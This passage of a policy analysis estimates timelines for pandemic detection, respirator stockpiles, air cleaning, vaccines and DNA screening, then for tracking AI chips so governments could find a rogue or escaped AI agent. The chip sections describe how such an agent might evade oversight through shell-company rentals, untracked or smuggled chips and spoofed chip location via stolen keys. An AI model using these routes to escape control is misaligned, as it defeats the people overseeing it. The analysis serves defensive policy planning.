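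The pilot would fall far short of a sensitive national system. Detecting a virus like SARS-CoV-2 when 0.01 per cent of people are infected would take 42 billion reads per site each week, so the planned output of 80 billion read pairs would be enough for only a few sites. SecureBio says its laboratory can process more than 80 samples a week but has run well below that because sequencing supplies are so expensive. More money could quickly remove this constraint.

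Grimm estimates that a national system would take two to three years to build and cost up to $100 million a year. He allows two to four years to develop software that can analyse the volume of data involved. His plan includes $44 million for traveller swabs at 20 airports, $10 million for aircraft sewage at six, and $26 million for leftover samples from patients who tested negative for known diseases. Simulations suggest that the swabs would reveal a new respiratory pathogen before 0.015 per cent of air travellers had caught it, and the aircraft sewage before 0.04 per cent had. Grimm worked at the Nucleic Acid Observatory, so he knew the technology well but also had an interest in its expansion.

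The growth of PCR testing since 2020 suggests that this is feasible. The CDC's network took about three years to cover 45 per cent of Americans, during an emergency, with generous funding and one well-known virus to look for. Metagenomic sequencing is harder, and Psomopoulos et al. (2026) list the need for skilled staff among the challenges of using it to monitor sewage. But a new network could use samples that treatment plants already collect. In an encouraging example from Mark-Carew and colleagues, the number of sites testing for the type of influenza behind bird flu rose from 25 to 551 in a year when the disease spread among American dairy cattle in 2024.

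Coverage can stop growing long before it is complete. The same network reached less than half the population in its first three years and had no net growth in the fourth. The remaining people are likely to be harder to reach, since many live in places with small treatment plants or none. Doubling the three years would therefore underestimate the time needed for full coverage.

### Money, data and the right to raise an alarm

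A government can buy sequencing machines in a few months, but legislators usually approve its budget one year at a time. Grimm wanted $80 million for the CDC's metagenomic monitoring alone, more than the president later requested for all of the agency's genomic surveillance. Adalja and colleagues say uncertain grants also make it hard to recruit and keep staff. If trained people leave when a grant ends, a later grant has to pay for some of the preparation again.

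Gaps in data sharing cause separate delays. The CDC and the American armed forces run largely parallel systems, and some states share much less with the federal government than others do. In at least some cases, nobody routinely passes airport results to the nearest city. Adalja and colleagues call this a problem of governance, not technology. Privacy rules could also take time, because sequencing all the genetic material in sewage picks up human DNA.

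Better administration can still make reporting much faster. Mark-Carew and colleagues found that the median time from collecting a PCR sample to reporting the result fell from 14 days to seven between 2022 and 2023. Laboratories tested a typical sample within two or three days, and uploading the result took another four. Ten health departments had automated their uploads by the end of 2024, but most still sent data by hand.

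Somebody must then decide whether a result justifies an alarm. Truthout's *CDC Maps Are Downplaying the Current Surge in COVID-19 Infections* (2026) reports that between 2024 and 2026 the CDC raised its threshold for "high" COVID-19 activity in sewage by more than 75 per cent, without announcing the changes in advance. The same measurement can therefore justify an alarm one year and not the next. Truthout strongly criticises the agency, which has given technical reasons for the revisions.

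Agreement is harder to reach across borders. In January 2020 the World Health Organization's emergency committee met for two days and could not agree on whether COVID-19 was an international emergency. The organisation declared one a week later, and in a week an outbreak that doubles every three days grows fivefold. Officials already had hundreds of confirmed patients by then. They would have much less reason to close an airport if their only evidence were a few unusual genetic sequences from sewage.

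Governments can settle some of this in advance, such as how many reads require a second test, who must receive the result within a day, and what evidence is enough for a public warning. Practising with harmless test samples would reveal missing contacts before an outbreak. False alarms would remain a problem, because officials who have closed an airport unnecessarily will hesitate to act on the next warning.

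### How long for each level of coverage?

In the estimates below, a pilot covers about twenty cities and gives results in three days. A national system combines Grimm's airport and clinic programme with sewage sequencing in the largest cities. Near-global coverage means most countries have a similar system. The pilot's first figure is SecureBio's target, and the national system's first range comes from Grimm. The other estimates are judgements based on the history above.

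| Coverage | Equipment and staff | Funding, data sharing and agreement | Required time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast pilot | about 1 year | up to 1 year | 1 to 2 years |
| National system | 2 to 4 years | 1 to 3 years | 3 to 7 years |
| Near-global coverage | 4 to 8 years | 2 to 6 years | 6 to 14 years |

The totals assume that building starts only after governments have found the money and agreed how to use the results. If building overlaps with that work, the national system could be ready in two to four years. A new federal programme needs at least about a year to get from a proposal to a budget, and three years allows for a couple of failed requests.

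The near-global estimate is based on two rounds of national programmes. Rich countries build theirs at the same time in the first round, and countries that need new laboratories and outside money follow in the second. Starting both rounds together would save several years, but donors would have to pay for a system before anyone had shown that it worked on a national scale. Wars, or governments that refuse to share data, could leave gaps for much longer than 14 years.

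A cheaper alternative is to monitor the largest international airports and rely on travellers to bring the pathogen to them. Detection follows the best-part rule to some extent, since one good laboratory can alert the whole world, and an airport network could be ready about as soon as a national system. But it could detect an outbreak later than a local system would, because infected travellers are mixed with travellers from everywhere else. Suppose an outbreak begins in a distant city of 10 million people, and one in every hundred travellers at the monitored airports comes from there. If travellers from the city are as likely to be infected as its other residents, 0.015 per cent of all travellers will carry the virus only when 1.5 per cent of the city, or 150,000 people, does. A system in the city that could detect the virus at the same 0.015 per cent would have found it at 1,500 infections,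 about 20 days earlier if cases doubled every three days.

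## How long would it take to prepare the response to a pathogen?

Detecting an outbreak protects people only if a response is ready. If cases double every three days, a virus spreads from 0.01 per cent of a city's population to 10 per cent in about a month, so any countermeasure that takes longer than that to make has to exist before the outbreak.

Respirators, filtered air and germicidal ultraviolet light work against any airborne pathogen, so factories can make the equipment years in advance. Tests, drugs and vaccines have to match a particular pathogen, so much of the work on them cannot begin until somebody has identified it. This difference matters more in a deliberate attack. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), the biologist Kevin Esvelt warns that one person with a list of suitable viruses could start several pandemics at once. The same respirators would protect people in all of them,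 but each would need its own vaccine.

### Respirators for essential workers

Most people can avoid infection for a while by staying at home, but some must keep working to supply water, power and food. Estimates of how many workers this takes vary widely. Andrew Snyder-Beattie's *The four pillars* puts the number at 12 to 45 million in the United States. *Estimated N95 Respirator Needs for Nonhealthcare Essential Workers in the United States*, by Fechter-Leggett, Fedan and colleagues, counts 85 million outside healthcare because it follows a government list that includes shop assistants and teachers. Esvelt estimates about 10 per cent of the population.

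An N95 is a disposable mask that filters at least 95 per cent of airborne particles, but it may not protect workers well enough. *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025) cites an analysis in which N95s failed to keep indoor workers safe from a virus as contagious as measles. An elastomeric respirator has replaceable filters and a rubber or silicone facepiece that seals better than an N95. It costs $20 to $40 and can last for thousands of shifts, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*.

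The time needed to build a stock is the number of workers, times the units each one needs, divided by yearly output.

| Stock | Workers | Units each | Yearly output | Years to stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, disposable, 2 a week for 40 weeks | 85 million | 80 | 3.6 billion | 1.9 |
| US, disposable, 5 a week for 40 weeks | 85 million | 200 | 3.6 billion | 4.8 |
| US, reusable | 85 million | 1 | 20 million (assumed) | 4.3 |
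| World, reusable | 820 million | 1 | 100 million (assumed) | 8.2 |

The rates of use for disposables come from Fechter-Leggett and colleagues. The output of 3.6 billion is what a group of American manufacturers said they could make in March 2021, according to Roll Call's *Masks stack up in US warehouses as nurses reuse N95 respirators* (2021). Many mask makers have since closed, so output is probably lower now. The world row applies Esvelt's 10 per cent to 8.2 billion people.

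The table doesn't account for shelf life, which limits a stock to yearly output times the number of years the product lasts. N95s last about five years, so American factories would have to run at almost full capacity forever to maintain the 17 billion masks in the second row. Reusable facepieces last about ten years, but their filters last only five. At 100 million sets of filters a year, the world's stock would stop growing at 500 million. Reaching 820 million would require 164 million sets a year.

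Increasing production only after an outbreak begins would be far too slow. The American national stockpile held about 540 million N95s in 2022, and the Federation of American Scientists calculates that these would last 50 million workers only about ten days. The manufacturer 3M had doubled its output by mid-March 2020 by using idle machines, but it expected the next doubling to take up to a year (Bangkok Post's *3M CEO on N95 masks*). 3M's *Preparing Nations and Protecting Lives* reports that demand for protective equipment meanwhile reached 20 to 40 times the normal level. Tinglong Dai said at a National Academies workshop that the United States could not raise production twentyfold even in a year, because too few people know how to build the capacity. Small product lines can grow faster. ILC Dover, which makes powered respirators, says it began raising output thirtyfold in 2020, though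 a shortage of hoods then threatened to hold it back.

A country with enough masks also has to get them to the workers who need them. In 2021, the American manufacturers had 233 million masks in warehouses while nurses were reusing dirty ones. Snyder-Beattie's target is for most of the world's critical workers to have a reusable respirator within 24 hours of needing it, which in practice means storing respirators at or near workplaces.

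### Who keeps the stock fresh, and will people wear it?

Stockpiles are easy to neglect. Many American states have started discarding the equipment they bought in 2020 as it expires. *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators in Increasing Respiratory Protection* (Walker, Straus et al., 2024) reports that the national stockpile has no specific mandate to hold protective equipment, and that the emergency funds that paid for it have run out. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) still described most of the stockpiled respirators as foreign-made disposables.

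Supporters of reusable respirators reply that these are much easier to maintain. They take up about 1.5 per cent of the warehouse space of an equivalent supply of N95s, and the Federation of American Scientists estimates that they would cost an employer about $3 per critical worker per year. Walker and colleagues recommend spreading purchases over the product's shelf life, so that factories have steady orders and the whole stock doesn't expire at once. This helps with the cost, but a government can still cancel the yearly purchase whenever the last pandemic seems distant. Britain, for example, still plans to maintain its stocks under a £1 billion preparedness programme, according to Cleanroom Technology's *UK Health Security Agency to expand PPE stockpile*.

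Getting people to wear protective equipment is harder. Speakers in the National Academies' *Personal Protective Equipment for Influenza A(H5N1) in High-Risk Farm Settings* (2026) described dairy workers who find tight respirators unbearable in hot milking parlours, and warned that workers are unlikely to wear equipment if nobody explains why they need it. Snyder-Beattie replies that people would be highly motivated if infection meant certain death. That is plausible for a pathogen that kills quickly and visibly, but not for one that spreads for months before anyone falls seriously ill.

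Small lapses also matter more as the equipment gets better. Suppose a respirator cuts exposure a hundredfold, but the worker takes it off for 5 per cent of the time spent near infected people. Total exposure is then 0.05 + 0.95/100, or about 6 per cent of what it would have been without the respirator, so exposure falls only about 17-fold. Workers therefore need somewhere safe to eat and rest.

Snyder-Beattie calculates that if two people wear respirators that filter 99 per cent of particles in each direction, transmission between them falls 10,000-fold. But many existing respirators don't filter exhaled air, and American workplace rules assume that a half-face respirator cuts exposure only tenfold in ordinary use. Two tenfold reductions would cut transmission only 100-fold, which is still valuable but may not stop a very contagious virus.

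### Cleaning the air

Clean air protects people without any effort on their part. In a room where air mixes well, the concentration of virus is roughly inversely proportional to how often clean air replaces the room's air. Going from two air changes an hour to six in an office cuts the concentration by two thirds. A 90 per cent cut would take 20 changes an hour, which is about what Esvelt reports for aircraft. He considers such ventilation expensive and often noisy for ordinary buildings.

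Portable filters are already on sale, and people can build crude ones from a fan and furnace filters. Snyder-Beattie wants to find out whether ordinary people could retrofit a building within two weeks using materials they already have or stockpiled materials. He aims to remove 99.9 to 99.999 per cent of pathogens from the environment. One option is to fill rooms with triethylene glycol vapour, an industrial chemical that appears to kill airborne pathogens and to be safe to breathe. The United States already makes enough to treat all its industrial floorspace continuously, but researchers still need to test how well this works and how safe it is.

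Ultraviolet light could do more with less noise. Conventional germicidal lamps can harm skin and eyes, so installers point them at the upper part of a room. Far-UVC light, with a wavelength of about 222 nanometres, hardly penetrates the outer layers of skin and eyes, so it could shine on people directly. Esvelt estimates that each dose of 1 to 2 millijoules per square centimetre reduces infectious pathogens by about 90 per cent.

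How useful the lamps are depends on how much exposure is safe. In 2022, one of the two main advisory bodies had a limit of 23 millijoules per square centimetre a day, while the other allowed about 20 times as much for skin (478). A lamp that spread the lower dose evenly over an eight-hour day would take roughly 20 to 40 minutes to eliminate 90 per cent of pathogens. At the higher dose it would take one or two minutes, which is fast enough to protect people who share a room.

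The evidence that the lamps are safe was encouraging but thin. One volunteer's skin showed only slight bronzing after a dose of 18,000 millijoules per square centimetre, and hairless mice prone to skin cancer showed no effects after 66 weeks of exposure. These experiments cannot establish how decades of exposure would affect millions of people. The lamps can also produce ozone, though Esvelt expects that catalysts could keep it at safe levels.

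Esvelt proposes running the missing studies at once by installing lamps at many workplaces, switching them on at a random half, and comparing infections over a year. A good result would also give employers a financial reason to install them. The trial would not settle whether the lamps are safe in the long term, but people might reasonably accept that uncertainty in a sufficiently lethal pandemic. They would still need the lamps, which in 2022 cost $10,000 to $20,000 per 100 square metres per year. Far-UVC LEDs needed to become at least 50 times more efficient to compete.

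### Tests, drugs and the 100 Days Mission

Tests are the quickest medical response to prepare. Researchers designed a PCR test for Covid-19 within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but American regulators did not authorise an over-the-counter rapid home test until December 2020. Esvelt argues that daily testing of everyone in an affected region could control most pandemics, provided the test detects infections before people are most contagious and those who test positive isolate.

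Drug treatment can be available quickly if an existing drug works. By June 2020 a British trial had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among severely ill Covid-19 patients. Paxlovid, a pill that targets the virus itself, reached American patients only in December 2021, although Pfizer had started from earlier work on the related SARS virus.

For vaccines, the most prominent goal is the 100 Days Mission, which the G7 countries endorsed in 2021. It aims to have safe and effective vaccines, tests and treatments available within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. The first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine took 326 days from the publication of the virus's sequence to its authorisation in Britain:

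- 198 days until the final large trial began;
- 105 days until that trial produced its first results;
- 23 days until regulators authorised the vaccine.

The final trial alone took longer than 100 days. To meet the goal, regulators would therefore have to authorise a vaccine on less direct evidence, such as the immune response it produces and how similar vaccines have performed, while a large study continues during the rollout.

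That evidence has to exist beforehand. Researchers would need to develop prototype vaccines for each of the roughly 25 virus families known to infect people, and take them through early human trials. Covid-19 vaccines benefited from years of research on related coronaviruses. Hospitals would need trial plans that ethics committees had already approved. Manufacturers would need working production lines and stores of raw materials, and regulators would have to agree in advance on what they would accept. Snyder-Beattie doubts that any list of threats could be complete enough to stop a determined adversary. His main example is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses.

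Even a complete success might come too late for many people. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Esvelt said that the Omicron variant of Covid-19 infected half of Europe and a quarter of the United States within 100 days of first being sequenced. A virus released at several airports could spread faster.

Worldwide vaccination would also come long after the first authorised dose. Giving 8 billion people two doses each would take 16 billion doses. Manufacturers made about 11 billion Covid-19 doses in 2021, and at that rate production would take about 17 months. With the 100 days added, the total is nearly two years, even if factories reached full output immediately and every dose went where it was needed. Neither happened with Covid-19. A year after the first authorisation, more than half of the world's people had received a dose, but in low-income countries fewer than one in ten had.

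### Plans that put barriers first

These delays have led some biosecurity specialists to plan to use barriers before medicines. Esvelt's 2022 plan would delay the spread of dangerous knowledge and materials, detect outbreaks by sequencing, and protect essential workers with respirators until people could eliminate the virus. He estimates that equipping a seventh of the population would cost less than $300 per person, or roughly $15 billion for the United States if he means per person equipped. He gives no completion date for the stockpile.

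Snyder-Beattie's later plan is much cheaper and has a deadline. He thinks the United States could stockpile 30 million reusable respirators for less than $500 million by the end of 2027, with other countries following at a similar speed and cost per person. His budget for respirators, clean air and detection together is under $1 billion. The respirator budget allows less than $17 for each one, which is below the usual American price, so it relies on bulk discounts or cheaper designs. (Some overseas manufacturers claim to make them for under $5.)

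Snyder-Beattie is a managing director at the funder Coefficient Giving, which has begun to pay for parts of this work. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026) says that its biosecurity team expects to spend more than $100 million this year, and lists protective equipment and clean air among its core priorities. Germicidal ultraviolet light and medicines that work against many pathogens are not core priorities. Coefficient Giving has also supported ProEquip, which works on stockpiling respirators for infrastructure workers. But $100 million across all of biosecurity is far less than the American respirator stockpile would cost, so governments or other donors would have to pay for most of the stockpile.

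BlueDot Impact's *Respirator Stockpile Advocacy* envisages a campaign of two to three years to persuade a single government to commit to a national stockpile. A campaign that began in 2026 would probably not win that commitment until after the 2027 deadline, and the government would still have to order the respirators.

### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories can order synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers, and a skilled person could use it to make some viruses. To help prevent an attack, many suppliers compare orders with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. A rogue agent with no laboratory of its own would have to get an order past these checks or find someone who already had the material.

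Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, who screen orders voluntarily, claim to hold about 80 per cent of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity. The remaining 20 per cent matters because an attacker needs only one careless supplier. Esvelt found non-members easy to identify, and he presumes they do not screen. He estimates that secure and universal screening could reduce unauthorised access more than a hundredfold.

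President Biden's 2023 order on AI led to DNA screening rules for buyers with federal funding, which were due to take effect about 18 months after the order. In May 2025 President Trump told officials to revise or replace them. In 2026 Coefficient Giving was still looking for people to campaign for enforceable rules in the United States and the European Union. Passing those laws and getting suppliers to comply might take two to five years. Extending them to every country and to the machines that let laboratories make DNA themselves would take longer.

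### How long would the response take to prepare?

The estimates below combine the figures above with judgement. They assume that AI does not greatly speed up manufacturing, trials or legislation.

| Part of the response | Preparation before an outbreak | Time to useful coverage after the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Reusable respirators, rich countries | about 3.5 to 7 years | hours to days |
| Reusable respirators, near-global | about 7 to 15 years | days |
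| Improvised air cleaning | about 1 to 3 years | at least 2 weeks |
| Far-UVC in most shared buildings | about 5 to 15 years | already working |
| Mass testing | about 2 to 4 years | 1 to 3 months |
| New drugs | about 5 to 10 years | 6 months to 2 years |
| Vaccines | about 5 to 10 years | 100 days to the first dose, about 2 years worldwide |

The respirator estimate for rich countries is the time needed to make the stock plus two to three years of campaigning. At the assumed American rate, making 30 million respirators would take 1.5 years and making 85 million would take 4.3 years. The lower global figure assumes two years of campaigning and five years of production at 164 million respirators a year. The higher one allows for poorer countries starting only after richer ones have finished. The ranges for drugs and vaccines include time to develop prototypes and test them in people, and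 the far-UVC range includes time to study safety, make lamps cheaper and install them.

Respirators and vaccines cannot fully substitute for each other. Respirators can keep essential workers alive while others develop a vaccine, but few societies could shelter everyone else for two years. A government that wants to be ready soonest would buy respirators immediately and start the slower medical work at the same time.

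None of these times would be enough for a pathogen that survived in soil and dust, as mirror bacteria might. People would need protection from their surroundings as well as from one another. In *Envisioning a world immune to global catastrophic biological risks*, Shulman considers an extreme case in which everyone needs the conditions of a maximum-security biological laboratory. He guesses that some rich countries could manage this with today's technology if they had years of warning, but only by mobilising as they did in the Second World War and spending most of their economic output on it.

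## How long would it take to account for the world's AI chips?

A rogue agent has to run on computers somewhere. If governments knew where the world's AI chips were and who was using them, they might find the agent and shut it down, or discover a dangerous model before its training ended. Chips are easier to watch than software because they are physical objects, and a few companies design and make nearly all the advanced ones.

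Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips working together for weeks or months, but running the finished model takes far fewer. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from 2025 with 671 billion parameters, fits on one server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. That server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. A cluster of 100,000 of these chips would draw about 130 megawatts before cooling, as much as a small city.

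Accounting for the world's chips could therefore mean any of three goals, each much harder than the one before:

- finding the large clusters;
- verifying what their operators use them for;
- finding every small amount of compute on which a stolen or escaped model could run.

### Finding large clusters

Chipmakers already know who first bought their products, and governments know what they have licensed for export. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes records showing that by May the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for the internet company Tencent, though none had shipped by then.

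Such records become less reliable each time a chip changes hands. In a Shanghai data centre, reporters found Nvidia servers that the manufacturer, Gigabyte, had shipped to a customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*.

Large clusters are hard to hide because they use so much power. The research institute Epoch AI estimates the size of big data centres from satellite photographs and building permits. Cooling equipment is visible from above, and the amount of it gives a rough idea of how much power the building can use. This method doesn't require new technology or the owner's permission.

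Governments are also starting to collect data on power use directly. An American bill requires data centres to report their energy use to the Department of Energy (Mint, *What's in the Landmark Permitting Bill Heading to Trump's Desk*). The president signed it on 3 December 2026 (Neenan, 2026, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*). Since 2024 the European Union has required yearly reports from data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough for about 50 eight-chip servers. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their power use and their imports of GPUs, the most common type of AI chip (The Vanguard USA, 2026, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*).

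A government can't tell from power readings alone whether a building holds an AI cluster or ordinary web servers. But it can compare the readings with satellite images and records of chip deliveries, so anyone hiding a large cluster would have to falsify several kinds of evidence and make them agree.

### Checking who rents the chips

Many AI developers rent their compute, so the owner of a cluster may not be the one using it. On 15 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS 2026) announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around export controls by renting chips in other countries. A supplier now needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of compute to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. According to The Vanguard USA, the threshold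 is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips.

According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the threshold covers the combined capacity of linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading the work over several buildings. If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knew of the prohibited use (Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026)).

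The threshold is low enough to catch large training runs. At 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, 750 H100s would take about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. But a customer just below the threshold could still have more than 90 servers, each large enough to run DeepSeek-R1.

The rule also covers the wrong customers to catch rogue agents. It would not apply to an agent that rented servers through a shell company in Ireland. To find that agent, cloud companies would have to check every customer, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. Even then they could miss it, since criminals still manage to open bank accounts despite those checks.

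Customer checks can start quickly once a government decides to require them. The US rule on remote access to advanced AI chips took effect on 19 November, four days after it was announced (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). Data centres already serving the restricted companies have 90 days to get a licence. A court could overturn the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issued it, had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, and had asked Congress to extend its authority by law (WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)).

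### Can a chip show where it is?

A chip can reveal its approximate location by answering a signal from a trusted server. In optical fibre, a signal travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer comes back within 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Its owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. A chip in Shanghai would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, whereas one in Singapore could answer in a few milliseconds.

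The method also requires each chip to sign its answers with a secret key, so that another computer cannot answer for it. A thief who extracted the key could leave a computer in Singapore to answer in the chip's place and take the chip anywhere.

Much of this technology already exists. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites two sources who say that Alphabet, Google's parent company, locates its own AI chips in a similar way. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September 2026 that signals were also the cheapest way to check location.

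The chip industry's American trade association has publicly called the proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored them, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). They never put it in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

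Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool, introduced in late 2025, lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs, probably about 1 per cent of the world's AI chips or less. It estimates location partly from signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

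Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is software that runs on the customer's server, with no built-in satellite positioning or remote off switch (World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*). Because it is only software, it is quick to install on chips already in use. But a smuggler who controls the server could presumably remove it, and Nvidia would then know only that the chip had stopped reporting.

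### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop exported chips from being smuggled to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). At the start of December, lawmakers were still negotiating whether to include it in the annual defence bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads an AI safety campaign group, saw up to a 65 per cent chance that at least a couple of the proposed chip measures would pass, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

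The committee's version of the Chip Security Act requires a "chip security mechanism" but lets the Commerce Department choose the type, according to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The department could choose signals from the chip or periodic inspections, for example. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes the bill as more demanding, requiring chipmakers to track the location of their processors.

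The bill contains the clearest published timetable for this work. Exported chips would need a basic mechanism within a year of the bill becoming law, up from 180 days in the original version. Officials would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and then up to two more to require them, if they chose to. If the bill became law in December 2026, the basic mechanisms could start as late as December 2027 and any stronger ones as late as December 2030. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, finds this much too slow but notes that the department could act before the deadlines.

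Even prompt enforcement would leave a large gap, because the requirements apply only to chips sent abroad. Many of the largest clusters are in the United States, as are the developers from which a rogue agent seems most likely to escape. The bill was written to keep chips from China, and a law for finding rogue agents would also have to cover American data centres.

### Verifying what the chips are doing

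A chip can be where its owner says it is and still be training a forbidden model. Cloud companies can get some evidence of training from how their customers use the hardware, since training usually keeps thousands of chips exchanging data for weeks. But a developer could change this pattern to disguise a training run.

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a more reliable check. During training, each chip occasionally records a digital fingerprint of the model's parameters. The developer later gives inspectors a record of the training, and the inspectors repeat short pieces of it to see whether they get the same fingerprints. They also examine a random sample of chips for fingerprints that the record doesn't explain.

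Sampling works well against large training runs. If a secret run uses 1 per cent of the chips in a country, the chance that a sample of *m* chips includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.99^m.

With 300 chips, the chance is 95 per cent. But if an escaped model runs on a single server among a million, inspectors would have to examine 950,000 servers for the same chance of finding it.

Inspections also have to come with little warning. Rehman objects that the Chip Security Act refers only to "periodic" audits, which would let a smuggler move chips before the inspectors arrive. Nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits for the same reason.

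Some of the necessary hardware is already on sale. Since the H100, Nvidia's data-centre chips have been able to sign statements about their own configuration that outsiders can check. Engineers would still have to add secure records of what each chip computes and test them against people trying to cheat. Infobae reports that Foster plans to propose a stronger control in 2027. Advanced chips would need a licence to operate and would have to verify it before connecting. That could prevent some unauthorised use, but a licensed chip could still run a dangerous model.

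Reaching agreement between countries could take longer than the engineering. The United States and Russia began negotiating the New START nuclear treaty in 2009 and started inspections under it in 2011, but they already had decades of experience inspecting each other's weapons. Serious talks on the Chemical Weapons Convention began in 1980, countries signed it in 1993, and inspections started in 1997. AI chips have many more owners than nuclear missiles do, and most of those owners are private companies.

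### How quickly do tracked chips replace untracked ones?

Growth in the number of AI chips makes the first goal easier. Suppose that the world's total AI compute grows by a factor *g* each year, that every new chip is trackable from some date, and that nobody retires the old chips. After *t* years, the untracked share is

g^−t.

At g = 2.5, the untracked share falls to 16 per cent after two years and 6 per cent after three. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI compute had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s. At that rate, the share falls to 9 per cent after two years and 3 per cent after three.

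These are shares of total compute. New chips are faster than old ones, so the untracked share of the *number* of chips would fall more slowly.

The absolute amount of untracked compute doesn't fall, and it rises if some new chips go untracked. The last column below is for the case where 5 per cent of new compute goes untracked.

| Years of tracking | Untracked share, all new chips tracked | Untracked share, 5% escape | Untracked amount, 5% escape (start = 100) |
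|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100 |
| 1 | 30% | 34% | 112 |
| 2 | 9% | 14% | 149 |
| 3 | 3% | 8% | 275 |

After three years, 92 per cent of the world's compute would be tracked, but the amount of untracked compute would have nearly tripled. This is good progress for someone trying to find large training runs, because a developer relying on untracked chips would fall far behind. But a rogue agent needs a certain amount of compute regardless of the world's total, so it would have more places to hide than before.

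For the same reason, starting later leaves more compute untracked. If tracking had begun in January 2026, it would have left compute equivalent to 15 million H100s untracked. If tracking begins in December 2027 and compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, that figure will be about 160 million, though the shares in the table will be the same.

Old chips eventually wear out. If owners retired 20 per cent of the untracked chips each year and no more chips went untracked, the stock would take about 10 years to fall by 90 per cent and 21 years to fall by 99 per cent. One per cent of 160 million H100s is still enough for 200,000 eight-chip servers.

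Owners could shorten the time needed by registering old chips or installing software such as Fleet Intelligence on them. A few large cloud companies own a large share of the world's AI chips, so their cooperation would account for many chips quickly. But people hiding a rogue agent would not cooperate, and they would need only a few servers.

### Smuggling, tampering and chips from elsewhere

Nvidia has called the known smuggling cases "a drop in the ocean" compared with China's existing capacity. Those chips may be too few to matter much when the aim is to limit how fast a rival country can train models, but they may be all that a rogue agent needs. The office of Senator Mike Rounds says reports have identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. At an assumed $40,000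 a chip, $100 million buys 2,500 chips, enough for more than 300 eight-chip servers.

Rounds's bill, which the Senate had passed by May 2026, would pay people who report smuggling 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines. Informants can reveal chips that no tracking system covers. The government could start taking reports within 120 days of the bill becoming law.

Tampering is harder to deal with. The Chip Security Act would require officials to write rules for reporting chips whose location the mechanism fails to confirm, including any that someone has tampered with. But chips also stop responding when they break or lose their network connection. If 1 per cent of 10 million tracked chips stopped responding for those reasons in a year, inspectors would have 100,000 cases to examine, and the theft of an eight-chip server would add only eight more.

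American rules may also encourage customers to buy chips from elsewhere. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former member of Congress compares the chip bills with a 1998 law he voted for, which restricted exports of American satellites and led foreign manufacturers to design satellites without American parts. He says the Chinese company Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips within China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, but gives no source. If the figures are right and sales continue at that pace, Huawei alone will ship more than a million chips a year outside any American scheme.

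Supporters of tracking can reply that a light requirement, such as reporting which country a chip is in, would be a small burden on honest customers. That might reduce the number who switch, but bringing Chinese chips into the scheme would still require an agreement with China.

Many other machines are also outside these schemes. In 2025, for example, Apple began selling a desktop computer that no tracking law for data-centre chips covers, even though it has enough memory to run a compressed version of DeepSeek-R1 slowly.

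### Who would control the tracking system?

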